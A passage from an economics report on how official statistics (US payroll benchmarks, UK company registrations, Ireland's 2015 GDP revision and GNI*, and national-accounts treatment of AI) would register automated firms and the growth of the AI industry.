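BLS overcounted jobs in both years, whereas missing a boom among firms it had not yet found would have made its count too low. For the year to March 2024, the birth-death model forecast 1,365,000 jobs, but tax records later implied 1,109,000. The difference of 256,000 equals about two fifths of the revision to private employment, though BLS cautions that separating the sources of error is complex. For March 2025, the agency's early research pointed to other sources of error. Businesses had reported more employees to the survey than to the tax system, and those that did not answer the survey had less employment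 than those that did, so nonresponse made the estimate too high.

*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), which BLS published on 28 August, made a preliminary revision of only 0.1 percent to total jobs for March 2026, but the survey's sector estimates were no more accurate than the year before. BLS raised its figures for some sectors by a total of about 476,000 jobs and lowered the others by about 555,000. Added together regardless of direction, these revisions come to about 1.03 million jobs, compared with 930,000 in the preliminary revision for March 2025. The total changed less in 2026 because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, whereas nearly all the 2025 revisions were downward.

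| Sector | Preliminary revision, March 2026 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation and warehousing | +135,100 | +2.0 |
| Information | +87,000 | +3.0 |
| Construction | +62,000 | +0.8 |
| Wholesale trade | -86,200 | -1.4 |
| Retail trade | -154,600 | -1.0 |

BLS offers no evidence that the 3.0 percent increase in information came from AI companies that the survey had missed. The sector includes telephone companies, broadcasters, film studios and publishers as well as software firms, and the survey's estimates for it are often wrong. BLS raised its estimate of the sector's employment by 3.0 percent in the 2021 revision and 2.7 percent in 2022, then lowered it by 2.1 percent in 2024, when AI companies were already growing quickly.

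Estimates for smaller groups generally have larger errors. BLS's preliminary state figures for March 2026 went up in 28 states and down in 22. In the previous round, errors for September 2025 ranged from -3.7 percent in Arkansas to +1.4 percent in Nevada (Lee and Todd 2026, *Revisions in State Establishment-based Employment Estimates Effective January 2026*). Automated firms would probably begin as a small part of a few industries, so an accurate national total would be little evidence of how well BLS was measuring them.

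The tax records give a nearly complete count, but they can misstate what some employers do. While preparing the 2024 revision, BLS learned that establishments with about 50,000 jobs, which its records had placed in computer manufacturing since 2005, were really corporate offices. The error did not affect the national job total. Lee and Todd describe a different problem in New York, where recorded employment at taxi and limousine services rose so much in early 2025 that BLS left the additional jobs out of its correction until it could investigate.

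### Company registrations as a faster measure

British statisticians face a similar wait. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a register of firms that have signed up for value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, or for PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. A company can exist for some time before it does either. About 85 percent of the firms that eventually reach the register do so within twelve months of incorporation, according to ONS figures that Galanakis and Savagar cite. That percentage leaves out companies that never reach the register.

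Galanakis and Savagar (2026), in *Tracking the Economy through Firm Creation*, tried to shorten the wait by using the legal register. Every British company has to register with Companies House, which publishes the details daily. They combined archived copies of the register with its online records to build a history of more than 10 million companies from 2012 to 2024, with each one's formation date, industry and postcode. When annual growth in registrations was one percentage point higher, growth in the official count of new businesses tended to be about 0.4 points higher two quarters later.

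They also tested whether registrations helped to predict the wider economy. They forecast employment growth from its own past, then added registrations and compared the errors. For employment twelve months ahead, the typical error fell by 21.5 percent. At three months it fell by under 5 percent, and this improvement largely disappeared when they used monthly instead of annual growth rates. Adding registrations made forecasts of output worse at every horizon. Registrations are therefore an early sign of new companies and, to some extent, of hiring, but a poor guide to how much those companies will produce.

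Part of the reason may be that registration is a legal event. Some registered companies are dormant, and sole traders do not appear on the register. Galanakis and Savagar also note that a rise in registrations can precede a rise in employment without causing it, since entrepreneurs and established employers may be responding to the same expectations. A regulator watching automated firms would find the daily register most useful for detecting reorganisation. If a firm set up forty British subsidiaries, their names would be public almost at once, months before most of them reached the ONS register, but the daily register would not show which of them did any business. If software made companies much cheaper to create, registrations could also rise without a matching rise in activity, and the relationship that Galanakis and Savagar measured might no longer hold.

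### What a headcount can say about an automated firm

The US payroll survey finds firms through their employees. A company with no employees has no reason to hold an unemployment-insurance account, so it would normally be missing from the US register however old or large it was. The British register is more likely to include such a company, because a firm with enough sales has to register for VAT even if it employs nobody.

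An automated firm with five employees would fall into BLS's smallest size class whatever its revenue, and BLS would be unlikely to select it for its monthly survey. Selecting it wouldn't help much, because the survey covers employees, pay and hours but not sales. The firm's sales could multiply within a year while its monthly reports stayed the same.

Much business already takes place outside payrolls. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite Census Bureau figures showing that 30.4 million American businesses without employees took in $1.75 trillion in 2023. These businesses averaged $57,600 each and most are part-time, so they are much smaller than the companies in Critch's production web. Payroll counts also miss contractors at much larger firms, because contractors are not employees. Esposito and Zhang repeat a press report that one supplier of human-made training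 data for AI was paying about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

They mainly argue that payroll statistics record job losses promptly and new work late, since a founder may work alone or hire freelancers for years before taking on staff. They illustrate this with a simulated economy in which AI improves over seven years and total hours of paid work dip by 0.23 percent before recovering. When they delay the recording of new work by one to three years on average, the measured dip is between 0.6 and 1.0 percent, and the measured recovery comes up to five years after the actual one. The size of the distortion depends on their assumptions, but its direction follows from how the statistics work, so a fall in headcount can exaggerate the harm to workers while the same figures miss the growth of the firms replacing them.

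Esposito and Zhang compared payrolls in 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026 and found no clear difference in job losses at existing establishments between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

Once a firm has automated, its headcount is useful mainly when combined with other records. A tax authority that matched payroll records with sales could look for firms whose revenue per employee had risen suddenly, without waiting for a survey to find them. The search would also turn up many companies with no unusual software, such as subsidiaries that hold a multinational's patents and collect large royalties with few staff.

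## Ireland in 2015: a few companies reorganise and GDP rises 26 percent

Subsidiaries that hold a multinational's patents can distort a whole country's accounts, as they did in Ireland. In March 2016, according to eolas Magazine, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 7.8 percent in 2015. On 12 July the office raised the figure to 26.3 percent. Other measures had risen far less. The office's press statement the next day, *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), listed increases of 4.5 percent in personal consumption, 2.6 percent in employment and 8.2 percent in the volume of retail sales.

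Most of the difference came from a handful of multinationals that had transferred patents, software and similar intangible assets to companies in Ireland. In some cases they did this by making the company that already owned the assets an Irish resident. The Central Statistics Office's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions* reports that these transfers added €300 billion to the country's capital stock, more than Ireland's GDP for the year.

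### When the companies moved

The best evidence on timing concerns Apple, although the statistics office did not name the company. *What Apple did next* (2018), a post by the Irish economist Seamus Coffey on the blog Economic Incentives, dates Apple's new structure to 1 January 2015. Until then, an Irish-registered subsidiary with an American board held the licence to use Apple's intellectual property outside the Americas. It hired manufacturers in China, sold the products around the world, and made a profit of about $25 billion on revenue of about $68 billion in 2014. It was not resident in any country for tax purposes. Ireland changed its law to stop this, and Apple made its Irish subsidiaries resident in Ireland.

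The revised statistics change suddenly in the first quarter of 2015. Coffey found that quarterly exports of goods rose by around €15 billion and quarterly depreciation (the estimated loss in value of companies' assets) rose by more than €6 billion. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) found that the relocations reduced Ireland's net external position (what its residents own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners) by €200 billion in the same quarter. The aircraft-leasing company AerCap also moved most of its €39 billion in assets to Ireland early that year, according to The Irish Times' *Handful of multinationals behind 26.3% growth in GDP*.

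The annual GDP figure therefore showed the moves about 18 months after they happened. Part of that delay was the wait for the year to end, but the March 2016 estimate already covered all of 2015. Coffey concludes that it left out Apple's manufacturing business. The July estimate added €56.6 billion to exports and €20.2 billion to imports. The Central Statistics Office says it included contract manufacturing in that estimate because of new information from the companies it surveys. Apple did not publicly confirm its restructuring until November 2017, after journalists obtained leaked documents and nearly three years after the new structure took effect.

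### How GDP rises when patents move

GDP rises because of the income the assets earn after they are transferred. The transfer itself adds nothing to GDP. If an Irish company buys a patent from abroad, the purchase counts as both investment and an import, which cancel out. If a whole company becomes resident in Ireland, its assets join the capital stock without being counted in GDP.

Suppose a foreign-owned company in Ireland sells €600 million of phones. A contractor in Asia makes them for €200 million, including parts, and the Irish company pays €350 million in royalties to a sister company abroad that owns the patents. The remaining €50 million, €20 million in wages and €30 million in profit, is its contribution to Irish GDP. If the Irish company takes over the patents, it stops paying royalties and its contribution to GDP rises to €400 million, although the contractor makes the same phones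 and the Irish staff do the same work.

| € million a year, ignoring tax | Patents abroad | Patents in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 600 | 600 |
| Manufacturing and parts | 200 | 200 |
| Royalties paid abroad | 350 | 0 |
| **Contribution to GDP** | **50** | **400** |
| Depreciation of the patents | 0 | 300 |
| Profit credited to the foreign owner | 30 | 80 |
| **Contribution to gross national income** | **20** | **320** |
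| **Same, less depreciation of the patents** | **20** | **20** |

Gross national income (GNI) is GDP minus the income that foreigners earn in the country, plus the income that residents earn abroad. Irish economists had relied on it, or on the nearly identical gross national product, since the 1980s because it removes the profits of foreign-owned firms. In 2015 GNI was misleading too, because statisticians subtract only the foreign owner's profit after depreciation. The €300 million of depreciation in the example therefore stays in Irish national income, even though no Irish resident will ever receive it. *Global Production and Economic Globalization* (Connolly 2017), by an official at the statistics office, reports that depreciation doubled from €31 billion to €62 billion in the first estimates for 2015. Gross national product rose by 18.7 percent.

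The phones in the example never enter Ireland. If a company owns goods while a contractor makes them, national accounts credit the production to that company, wherever the factory is. They record an export when the company sells the goods abroad. Khder and colleagues show that Irish exports of this kind rose from €18.6 billion in 2014 to €78.6 billion in 2015.

The same data show that the example is too simple, because Ireland's total royalty payments rose in 2015 instead of falling. They went from €43.3 billion to €63.8 billion, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Much of the relocated business seems to have been new to the Irish accounts. It arrived with its intellectual property, so it added large sales with no matching royalty payments to deduct.

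Aircraft leasing played a smaller part. In its explanation to the Oireachtas (2016), the Irish parliament, the government mentioned imports of aircraft that earn substantial fees from lessees abroad but create few jobs.

### A revision with no company names

According to a statement to the Oireachtas (2016), the statistics office learned of the relocations through its Large Cases Unit, which works directly with the biggest multinational groups. The unit collects data on everything a group does in Ireland and can compare it with trade and corporation tax records. The March estimate did not include the relocations, but once the companies had reported, the office had actual transactions to work from.

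Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had to decide whether to accept the 26 percent figure. Its *Irish GDP revision* (2016), published nine days after the figure's release, judged the revision plausible on preliminary information. It contrasted the case with a 2006 revision of Greek GDP, which had depended on assumptions and was eventually reduced by Eurostat. Eurostat officials visited the Irish statistical office on 30 August and verified the results.

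Neither office would name the companies, because Irish and EU law forbid statisticians to publish anything that reveals an individual firm's data. Both offices also withheld some of the usual detail, because so few firms were responsible that even routine breakdowns could have identified them. The government told parliament that it could not work out from public data how much each cause had contributed, or exactly how many companies had moved.

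The office had stopped publishing separate figures for transport equipment and research assets, so outsiders had to estimate the split from their combined value, which rose by €260 billion in 2015. On Economic Incentives, Coffey noted that even a thousand second-hand wide-body jets, at €30 million each, would explain only €30 billion of the rise. He therefore attributed the other €230 billion to intangible assets, and thought Apple's licence was probably a large part of it.

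Morrin, another official at the Irish office, acknowledged in a presentation, *Measurement of Globalization in Economic Statistics* (2017), that confidentiality had hampered the office's explanations and that ill-informed commentary on social media had been hard to counter. He saw a case for EU countries to alert one another early when a large group moves, but noted that the other country involved may be outside the EU. Confidentiality would cause a similar problem with automated firms, because a statistical agency might know exactly which companies had reorganised but be legally barred from telling the public or their regulator.

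### Modified gross national income

In September 2016 the office convened the Economic Statistics Review Group, chaired by Philip Lane, then governor of Ireland's central bank. Its members came from government, universities, business and trade unions, and included Coffey. The group made 13 recommendations in December. The main one was a new measure of the size of the economy, modified gross national income (GNI*).

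GNI* is ordinary GNI minus income that ends up with foreigners but that the standard rules leave in. One deduction is depreciation on relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, for the reason the phone example illustrates. Another is the profit of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but whose shareholders live elsewhere. If such a company retains its profits, ordinary GNI counts them as Irish income until the company pays them out.

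| € billion, as first published | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | 275.6 |
| GNI | 165.9 | 207.2 | 227.7 |
| Less profits of relocated headquarters | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Less depreciation on intellectual property | 0.8 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| Less depreciation on leased aircraft | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| GNI* | 154.5 | 172.9 | 189.2 |

On these figures, which are not adjusted for inflation, GDP rose by 35 percent in 2015 and GNI* by 12 percent. Khder and colleagues later put GNI* growth at 8.6 percent. The choice of measure affects decisions about public borrowing. Government debt barely changed in 2015, but it fell from 104.5 to 76.9 percent of GDP and only from 131.6 to 116.5 percent of GNI*.

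The Central Statistics Office first published GNI* on 14 July 2017 (*Press Statement Macroeconomic Releases Year 2016 and Quarter 1 2017*, 2017), a year after the revision and two and a half years after Apple's reorganisation. The series was annual, and in its reply to the review group, the Central Statistics Office (2017) promised to work on quarterly figures but warned that depreciation on foreign-owned assets would be difficult to estimate soundly each quarter. It also planned a quarterly series on domestic demand that excludes leased aircraft and imported intellectual property.

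Khder and colleagues object that GNI* is an improvised measure designed for one country. They found that international organisations use it for Irish debt ratios, but academics and the economic press mostly still quote GDP.

### Whether the output was really Irish

The statistics office said that it had applied international rules correctly and that the results accurately reflected a highly globalised economy. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". A column in the Irish Times, *Do not be fooled by bizarre fiction of CSO growth figures*, argued that if the growth were real, the country would not be worrying about how to pay for its water company and college fees.

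The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defended the treatment in *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016). It argued that GDP would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the same patents and used them in the same way. It added that hardly anyone would have complained if the multinationals had moved machinery to Ireland instead of patents. The OECD also warned against reading GDP as a measure of living standards. Irish households' disposable income rose by 4.6 percent after inflation in 2015.

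Whether the patents belong in Ireland's national accounts depends on who their economic owner is. That is whoever bears the risks and gets the rewards of using them, who may not be the legal owner. The OECD thought that decision-making and control appeared to have moved to Ireland. Khder and colleagues were less sure, because the Irish companies' debts to foreigners rose along with their assets, which they took as a sign that the foreign parents kept ultimate control. It is hard to tell whether a subsidiary makes its own decisions, and they concluded that the patents had in effect been assigned to their legal owners by default. Outsiders cannot resolve this disagreement because the evidence is confidential.

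One alternative is to ignore where a group registers its patents and divide its worldwide profit among countries according to where it pays wages or makes sales. Researchers have tried this for American multinationals. Doing it routinely would require accounts for every unit of every group in each country. The OECD noted that the law does not let statistical agencies exchange individual companies' data for this purpose.

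Lane accepted the office's arithmetic and much of the criticism. The Oireachtas' *Report on the Revised Macroeconomic Indicators* (2017) records him telling a parliamentary committee that the headline numbers were correct but "do not tell us what we need to know". His position is the most convincing, because the office followed the rules, but anyone who used the total to judge Irish jobs, incomes or ability to repay debt would have been badly misled.

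### Reorganisation without growth

Irish GDP could jump in 2015 without any growth in Apple's worldwide business. If GDP had kept growing by 26.3 percent a year, the economy would have doubled in about three years, but it grew by 5.1 percent in 2016.

The usual cross-checks would not have revealed the moves either. Customs statistics missed most of the new exports because the goods never crossed the Irish border, and employment rose at an ordinary pace. Coffey estimates that Apple paid almost no Irish tax on the relocated profits because it could deduct the cost of the licence. Ireland had just raised the limit on such deductions from 80 to 100 percent of the relevant income.

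The distortion was conspicuous because Ireland is small. Eurostat expected the same revision to raise euro-area GDP by only 0.3 to 0.4 percent, which few people would have noticed. Ireland can still distort components of the euro-area figures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ireland Exports its Leprechaun* calculates that net exports appeared to add 1.2 percentage points to euro-area growth over 2017, and that Ireland accounted for about half of that. A few automated firms could similarly distort the figures for one industry or region by moving operations between subsidiaries.

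People planned the Irish reorganisations without automation, largely in response to tax rules that governments had announced in advance. The case is therefore not evidence that AI systems would restructure companies more often or more quickly. But the software that would make up much of an automated firm can, like a licence, change hands by contract while the staff and factories stay where they are. Further transfers of intellectual property followed in Ireland in 2017 and 2019, and Khder and colleagues found that they caused investment and imports to surge in the quarterly accounts. Each time, the Large Cases Unit could ask people at the companies what they had done, whereas an automated firm might have nobody who knew.

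## The AI industry in the national accounts

Irish statisticians could explain their country's extra GDP once a handful of companies told them what had moved. The American AI industry is harder to find in the official figures, although the value of the computing it used more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate category for AI, so even BEA economists have to estimate its effects indirectly.

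Most automated firms would presumably rent their AI capacity from the companies that train and run AI models, which are not automated firms themselves because they still employ thousands of people. A boom in automated firms should therefore appear early in the AI industry's sales, if statisticians can separate those sales from others.

### Where AI goes in the GDP tables

BEA builds its industry figures from supply and use tables, which list thousands of products and show which industries make and buy them. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that the tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade but have no category solely for AI. AI chips fall under semiconductors, models under software, and the work of developing them partly under research, and each of these categories also includes a lot of business unrelated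 to AI.

Much AI output also goes into other products. GDP counts final goods and services, so a purchase by one business from another is included only as part of the price of what the buyer eventually sells. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI services and charges households $10 million for wills and divorces. GDP rises by $10 million, which includes the AI company's $1 million, but a table of household spending records the full amount as legal services.

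If the law firm then cuts its fees to $8 million for the same work, household spending falls by $2 million. Measured output falls too, unless statisticians notice that legal advice has become cheaper. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that AI could reduce recorded output in this way while customers are served just as well. They compare AI with the steam engine. Supply and use tables from the industrial revolution, had they existed, would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved out of people's homes. Seeing that shift would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers.

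Free use leaves even less of a record. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, according to 2025 figures cited by Coyle and Poquiz. About 96 percent of users therefore paid no subscription.

Official statistics can also understate growth by missing improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index called a deflator. If spending on a product doubles while the price for a given quality halves, real output quadruples, but recorded output only doubles if the deflator misses the fall in price. Brookings' *Counting AI* gives the example of a software company that adds AI features to a product without changing its price. Customers get more for their money, so a good deflator would fall, but existing deflators are often too coarse or too slow to register the change.

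In August 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) announced that its next annual update would replace one software deflator, a consumer price index, with a composite that also covers game publishing and the hosting of websites and other computing services. None of the three components is specific to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that software prices have risen and that new AI features may be part of the reason. To the extent that they are, an index that adjusted for those features would show less inflation and so increase measured output.

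### What the 2025 standard changes

Countries compile their national accounts according to an international manual, the System of National Accounts. In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition to replace the one from 2008. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* explains that AI becomes a separately reported part of investment in computer software. Data also becomes an asset, in a separate category with databases. Statisticians value purchased AI at its market price, and AI that a company builds for its own use at what it cost to build.

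Valuing a model at cost is practical, but cost is a poor measure of what the model can do. Two models that each cost $1 billion to train would enter the accounts at about the same value even if one could run a company and the other could barely answer emails.

The new category covers software that firms own, but many firms rent AI by the month or by the request. An automated firm that rented all of its AI would have no AI assets to report under the new standard. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, a respondent to the consultation on the draft objected that the section on AI did not mention AI services. The proposed remedy was to add a phrase about them to a paragraph on cloud computing.

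*Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025) sets a target of 2029 to 2030 for all countries to apply the standard, with EU members likely to start in 2029. Minutes published by the UN Statistics Division describe those dates as only guidelines. Some countries have not yet adopted the 2008 edition. Others worry about the cost. Britain and the EU were among those that raised the issues of budgets and the comparability of figures between countries at the meeting that adopted the standard, according to *2025SNAについて* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025).

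The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) plans to start counting data as an asset in its 2028 comprehensive update. The effect on growth will probably be small. Trial estimates in the bureau's *Toward Economics Statistics On* raise average annual growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, bypass the official categories and start with electricity. For a given mix of chips, the amount of computing in a data centre rises in proportion to the power it uses. They combine projections of AI data centres' electricity use with data on which chips are installed and how much power each type draws. This gives the number of hours that each type of chip ran, which they multiply by its hourly rental price:

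value of computing = chip-hours × rental price per hour

Suppose each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A site that uses 150,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in an hour must be running 100,000 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the site produces $200,000 of computing an hour, or about $1.75 billion a year.

The result is an estimate of what the computing would have cost to rent, not a total of actual payments, because many companies own their chips. National accountants treat owner-occupied houses similarly, by estimating the rent owners would otherwise pay.

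| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing, $ billion | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Physical computing, millions of H100 equivalents | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and the second row converts all other chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work. Physical computing tripled each year while its value grew about 2.4-fold, because newer chips do more work for each dollar of rent.

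Korinek and McKelvey then estimate how much AI output the computing produced. They assume that companies used half of the computing for research and training and half for inference, which means running finished models to answer requests.

To measure the price of inference at constant quality, Korinek and McKelvey use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, on the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. Prices are per million tokens (fragments of words). They compare each performance level only with itself from one month to the next, so that an expensive new model does not look like a price rise. At constant performance, the price of a token fell by 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. But the length of models' answers also grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. After dividing by that factor, a dollar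 bought roughly 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier, and the deflator fell by 94 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey note that official indexes rarely fall by more than 20 to 30 percent a year, even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter companion paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that inference output grew about 39-fold a year, since spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold and each dollar bought 16 times as much. For training, they rely on earlier research that found the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two thirds a year. Combined with the growth in physical computing, this makes training output grow almost ninefold. The average of the two is about 24-fold, or growth of 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. Better algorithms account for the largest part of this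 growth.

How quickly a record of the industry goes out of date depends heavily on which of these measures a regulator is tracking. The table applies the earlier formula for growth and age to the 2025 growth rates.

| Measure | Doubling time | True size / recorded size at 131 days | At one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of computing | 9 months | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Physical computing | 7 months | 1.5 | 3.1 |
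| Quality-adjusted output | Under 3 months | 3.1 | 24 |

Quarterly accounts can roughly track the money in the AI industry, which is mostly what a tax authority or a lender needs to know. But if the quality adjustment is right, they cannot keep up with the amount of work AI systems can do.

The spending estimates are more reliable than the rest of the calculation, but they are still uncertain. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures depend on a forecast. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. After an adjustment for geography, the two estimates agreed reasonably well on the industry's size but less well on its growth. The worldwide estimate rose by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with about 145 and 142 percent for the United States.

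The equal split between training and inference is a guess based on anecdotes, because AI companies do not publish the figure. The split has a large effect on the estimated growth rate because inference output grows much faster than training output. The same method would give growth of about 1,500 percent a year if a quarter of computing went to inference, and about 3,000 percent if three quarters did. Both rates are very high, so the claim that output grew very fast does not depend on the exact split.

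The use of test scores is a bigger weakness. If a model matches last year's best score at a sixteenth of the cost, the deflator counts 16 times as much output per dollar, whether or not anyone has a use for the extra answers. The economics blog Conversable Economist objects that the adjustment measures what the industry supplies and ignores how much buyers value it. Speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and very little after that. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

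### AI as a country with its own GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a new measure, "AI GDP", which treats all data centres and AI laboratories as if they were on an island that trades with the rest of the economy. The island exports AI services and imports electricity and human labour. Training a model counts as investment because the island keeps the model and uses it later. The island's GDP, like any country's, is the value of its final output minus its imports.

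| $ billion, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Training | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | 11.9 |
| Less data-centre labour | 0.4 |
| Less labour for AI services | 11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the figure for AI services from computing costs, not recorded sales. They multiply the cost of inference computing by 1.5, based on data about AI companies' profit margins, and provisionally set the labour needed to provide the services at 10 percent of that computing cost. Their assumption that inference has a half share affects AI GDP much less than it affects real growth. A share of a quarter would put AI GDP at about $229 billion, and three quarters would put it at about $273 billion.

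A total of $250 billion is close to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year and reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 prices, which is about the size of the US economy. Nobody would have paid that much for the AI output of 2025, and customers bought so much of it only because the price had collapsed. The $31.2 trillion measures the growth in capacity since 2023, so it would be a mistake to add it to ordinary GDP or treat it as income that a government could tax.

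Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final products, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that official GDP is seriously wrong today. They worry that a statistical error that is harmless now could become large. Better computer chips and free websites made people more productive, so the number of people and the hours in their day limited the gains. That limit would weaken if AI replaced people.

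Recording what machines produce separately from what people produce would be useful in an economy with many automated firms, but the boundary would be difficult to draw. For example, machines do most of the work at an automated insurance company, but the company sells its policies to people, and its accounts would not separate the two activities.

### How BEA would build an AI account

BEA's own economists favour a more conventional approach, the satellite account, which is a supplementary set of figures that brings together an activity scattered across industries without changing GDP. BEA has compiled these accounts for outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. The digital economy made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022.

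Highfill and colleagues describe how an AI account would work. BEA would choose the relevant products in the supply and use tables, estimate how much of each product is AI, and then use the tables to calculate the industry's output, jobs and pay. Choosing the products requires a definition of AI, and reasonable people could disagree about, for example, whether building a data centre counts. Estimating the shares is harder because so few official data separate AI from other business:

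- American trade statistics have dozens of categories for semiconductors, but they mix AI chips with others.
- Employment surveys count data scientists and software testers, many of whom do not work on AI.
- The National Science Foundation asked companies about their spending on AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but it has not asked consistently since.

BEA might have to buy data from private firms, which can be expensive, or use the annual reports of companies such as Nvidia. An account built on annual reports could not be more recent than the reports. Highfill and colleagues say that new government surveys would take many years to produce usable figures.

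The Census Bureau planned to drop details of software investment from its main annual business survey, starting with the survey for 2025, to reduce the burden on respondents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected and asked the bureau to keep a question on software spending and add one on AI.

### Late figures or an effect that has not happened yet

Official statistics show a boom in AI investment but little sign that AI has changed the rest of the economy. If AI has already raised output and the statistics missed it, revised figures for the same months should eventually show the increase, as happened in Ireland. Revisions will not show an increase if most firms have not yet changed how they work.

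The Federal Reserve's staff mostly favour the second explanation. Carollo and colleagues, working mostly in June 2026, found that investment in data centres had risen sharply and that AI developers already accounted for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Effects on jobs were small and mixed. Productivity growth had picked up, but mainly for reasons that predated generative AI, and most firms used AI lightly or not at all. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but each group had stayed close to its earlier trend.

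That finding is compatible with experiments in which AI makes individual workers faster. Soto and colleagues explain that a programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the whole company 10 percent more productive if the delays are elsewhere. They also acknowledge that productivity in services is hard to measure, because statisticians often infer output from revenue and falling prices can distort the result.

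Highfill and Samuels did find an effect, but it depended on which sectors they counted as heavy users of AI. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labour, equipment and materials do not explain. In the quarter of sectors where the largest share of firms used AI in 2022, they estimated that productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster after 2021 than it otherwise would have. When they selected the sectors by AI use in 2018 instead, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The only difference between the two groups is that the 2022 group includes education and the 2018 group includes finance instead.

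The history of computers suggests that both explanations can be partly right. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics, and economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had contributed substantially. Highfill and Samuels recall that in the meantime BEA changed its method of adding up output in 1996 and began counting software as investment in 1999, while computer production itself accelerated. Korinek and McKelvey cite later research on the internet, which concluded that measurement errors were real but too small to explain two decades of slow productivity growth.

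Job counts help tell the two explanations apart because they do not depend on deflators. If automated firms had already replaced a large part of the workforce, payroll records would show it within months and tax records would confirm it within a year or so. The small effect on jobs up to mid-2026 is therefore probably real, but the small effect on output is less certain because it depends on price indexes that economists know to be weak for AI.

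### Power, chips and construction

Physical evidence of the AI industry's growth often appears before any figure for its output. Construction data come first, because a company must put up a building before filling it with computers. The Census Bureau publishes monthly figures for spending on private data centre construction, but Soto and colleagues note that most of a data centre's value is in the equipment. BEA's quarterly figures for investment in computers cover this equipment, but they also include ordinary office machines. Economists can extend the pre-2023 trend and attribute any investment above it to AI, but this method becomes less reliable as other things change.

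Company filings give larger and more specific numbers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, about 1.3 percent of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Some of that investment was unrelated to AI. At Amazon, which also owns warehouses, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025. The total also leaves out some AI investment, because large technology companies increasingly lease data centres built by others.

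These sums do not add to GDP in full, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP subtracts imports. Soto and colleagues estimate that in some recent quarters a surge in computer imports offset much of the contribution from AI investment.

Chip prices are another early sign. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Korean export prices therefore show when demand from data centres is outrunning supply, but not who is buying.

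Coyle and Poquiz recommend national electricity output as another readily available indicator of AI use. The forecasts they collected for growth in American data centres' power demand up to 2030 vary widely, from 7 to 18 percent a year. A bigger limitation is that AI output can grow much faster than power use. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, spending on electricity doubled, physical computing tripled and quality-adjusted output rose 24-fold, so each dollar of electricity produced about 12 times as much AI output as a year earlier. Electricity data would show the opening of a new data centre, but not that an automated firm had switched to a better model and taken on ten times the work.

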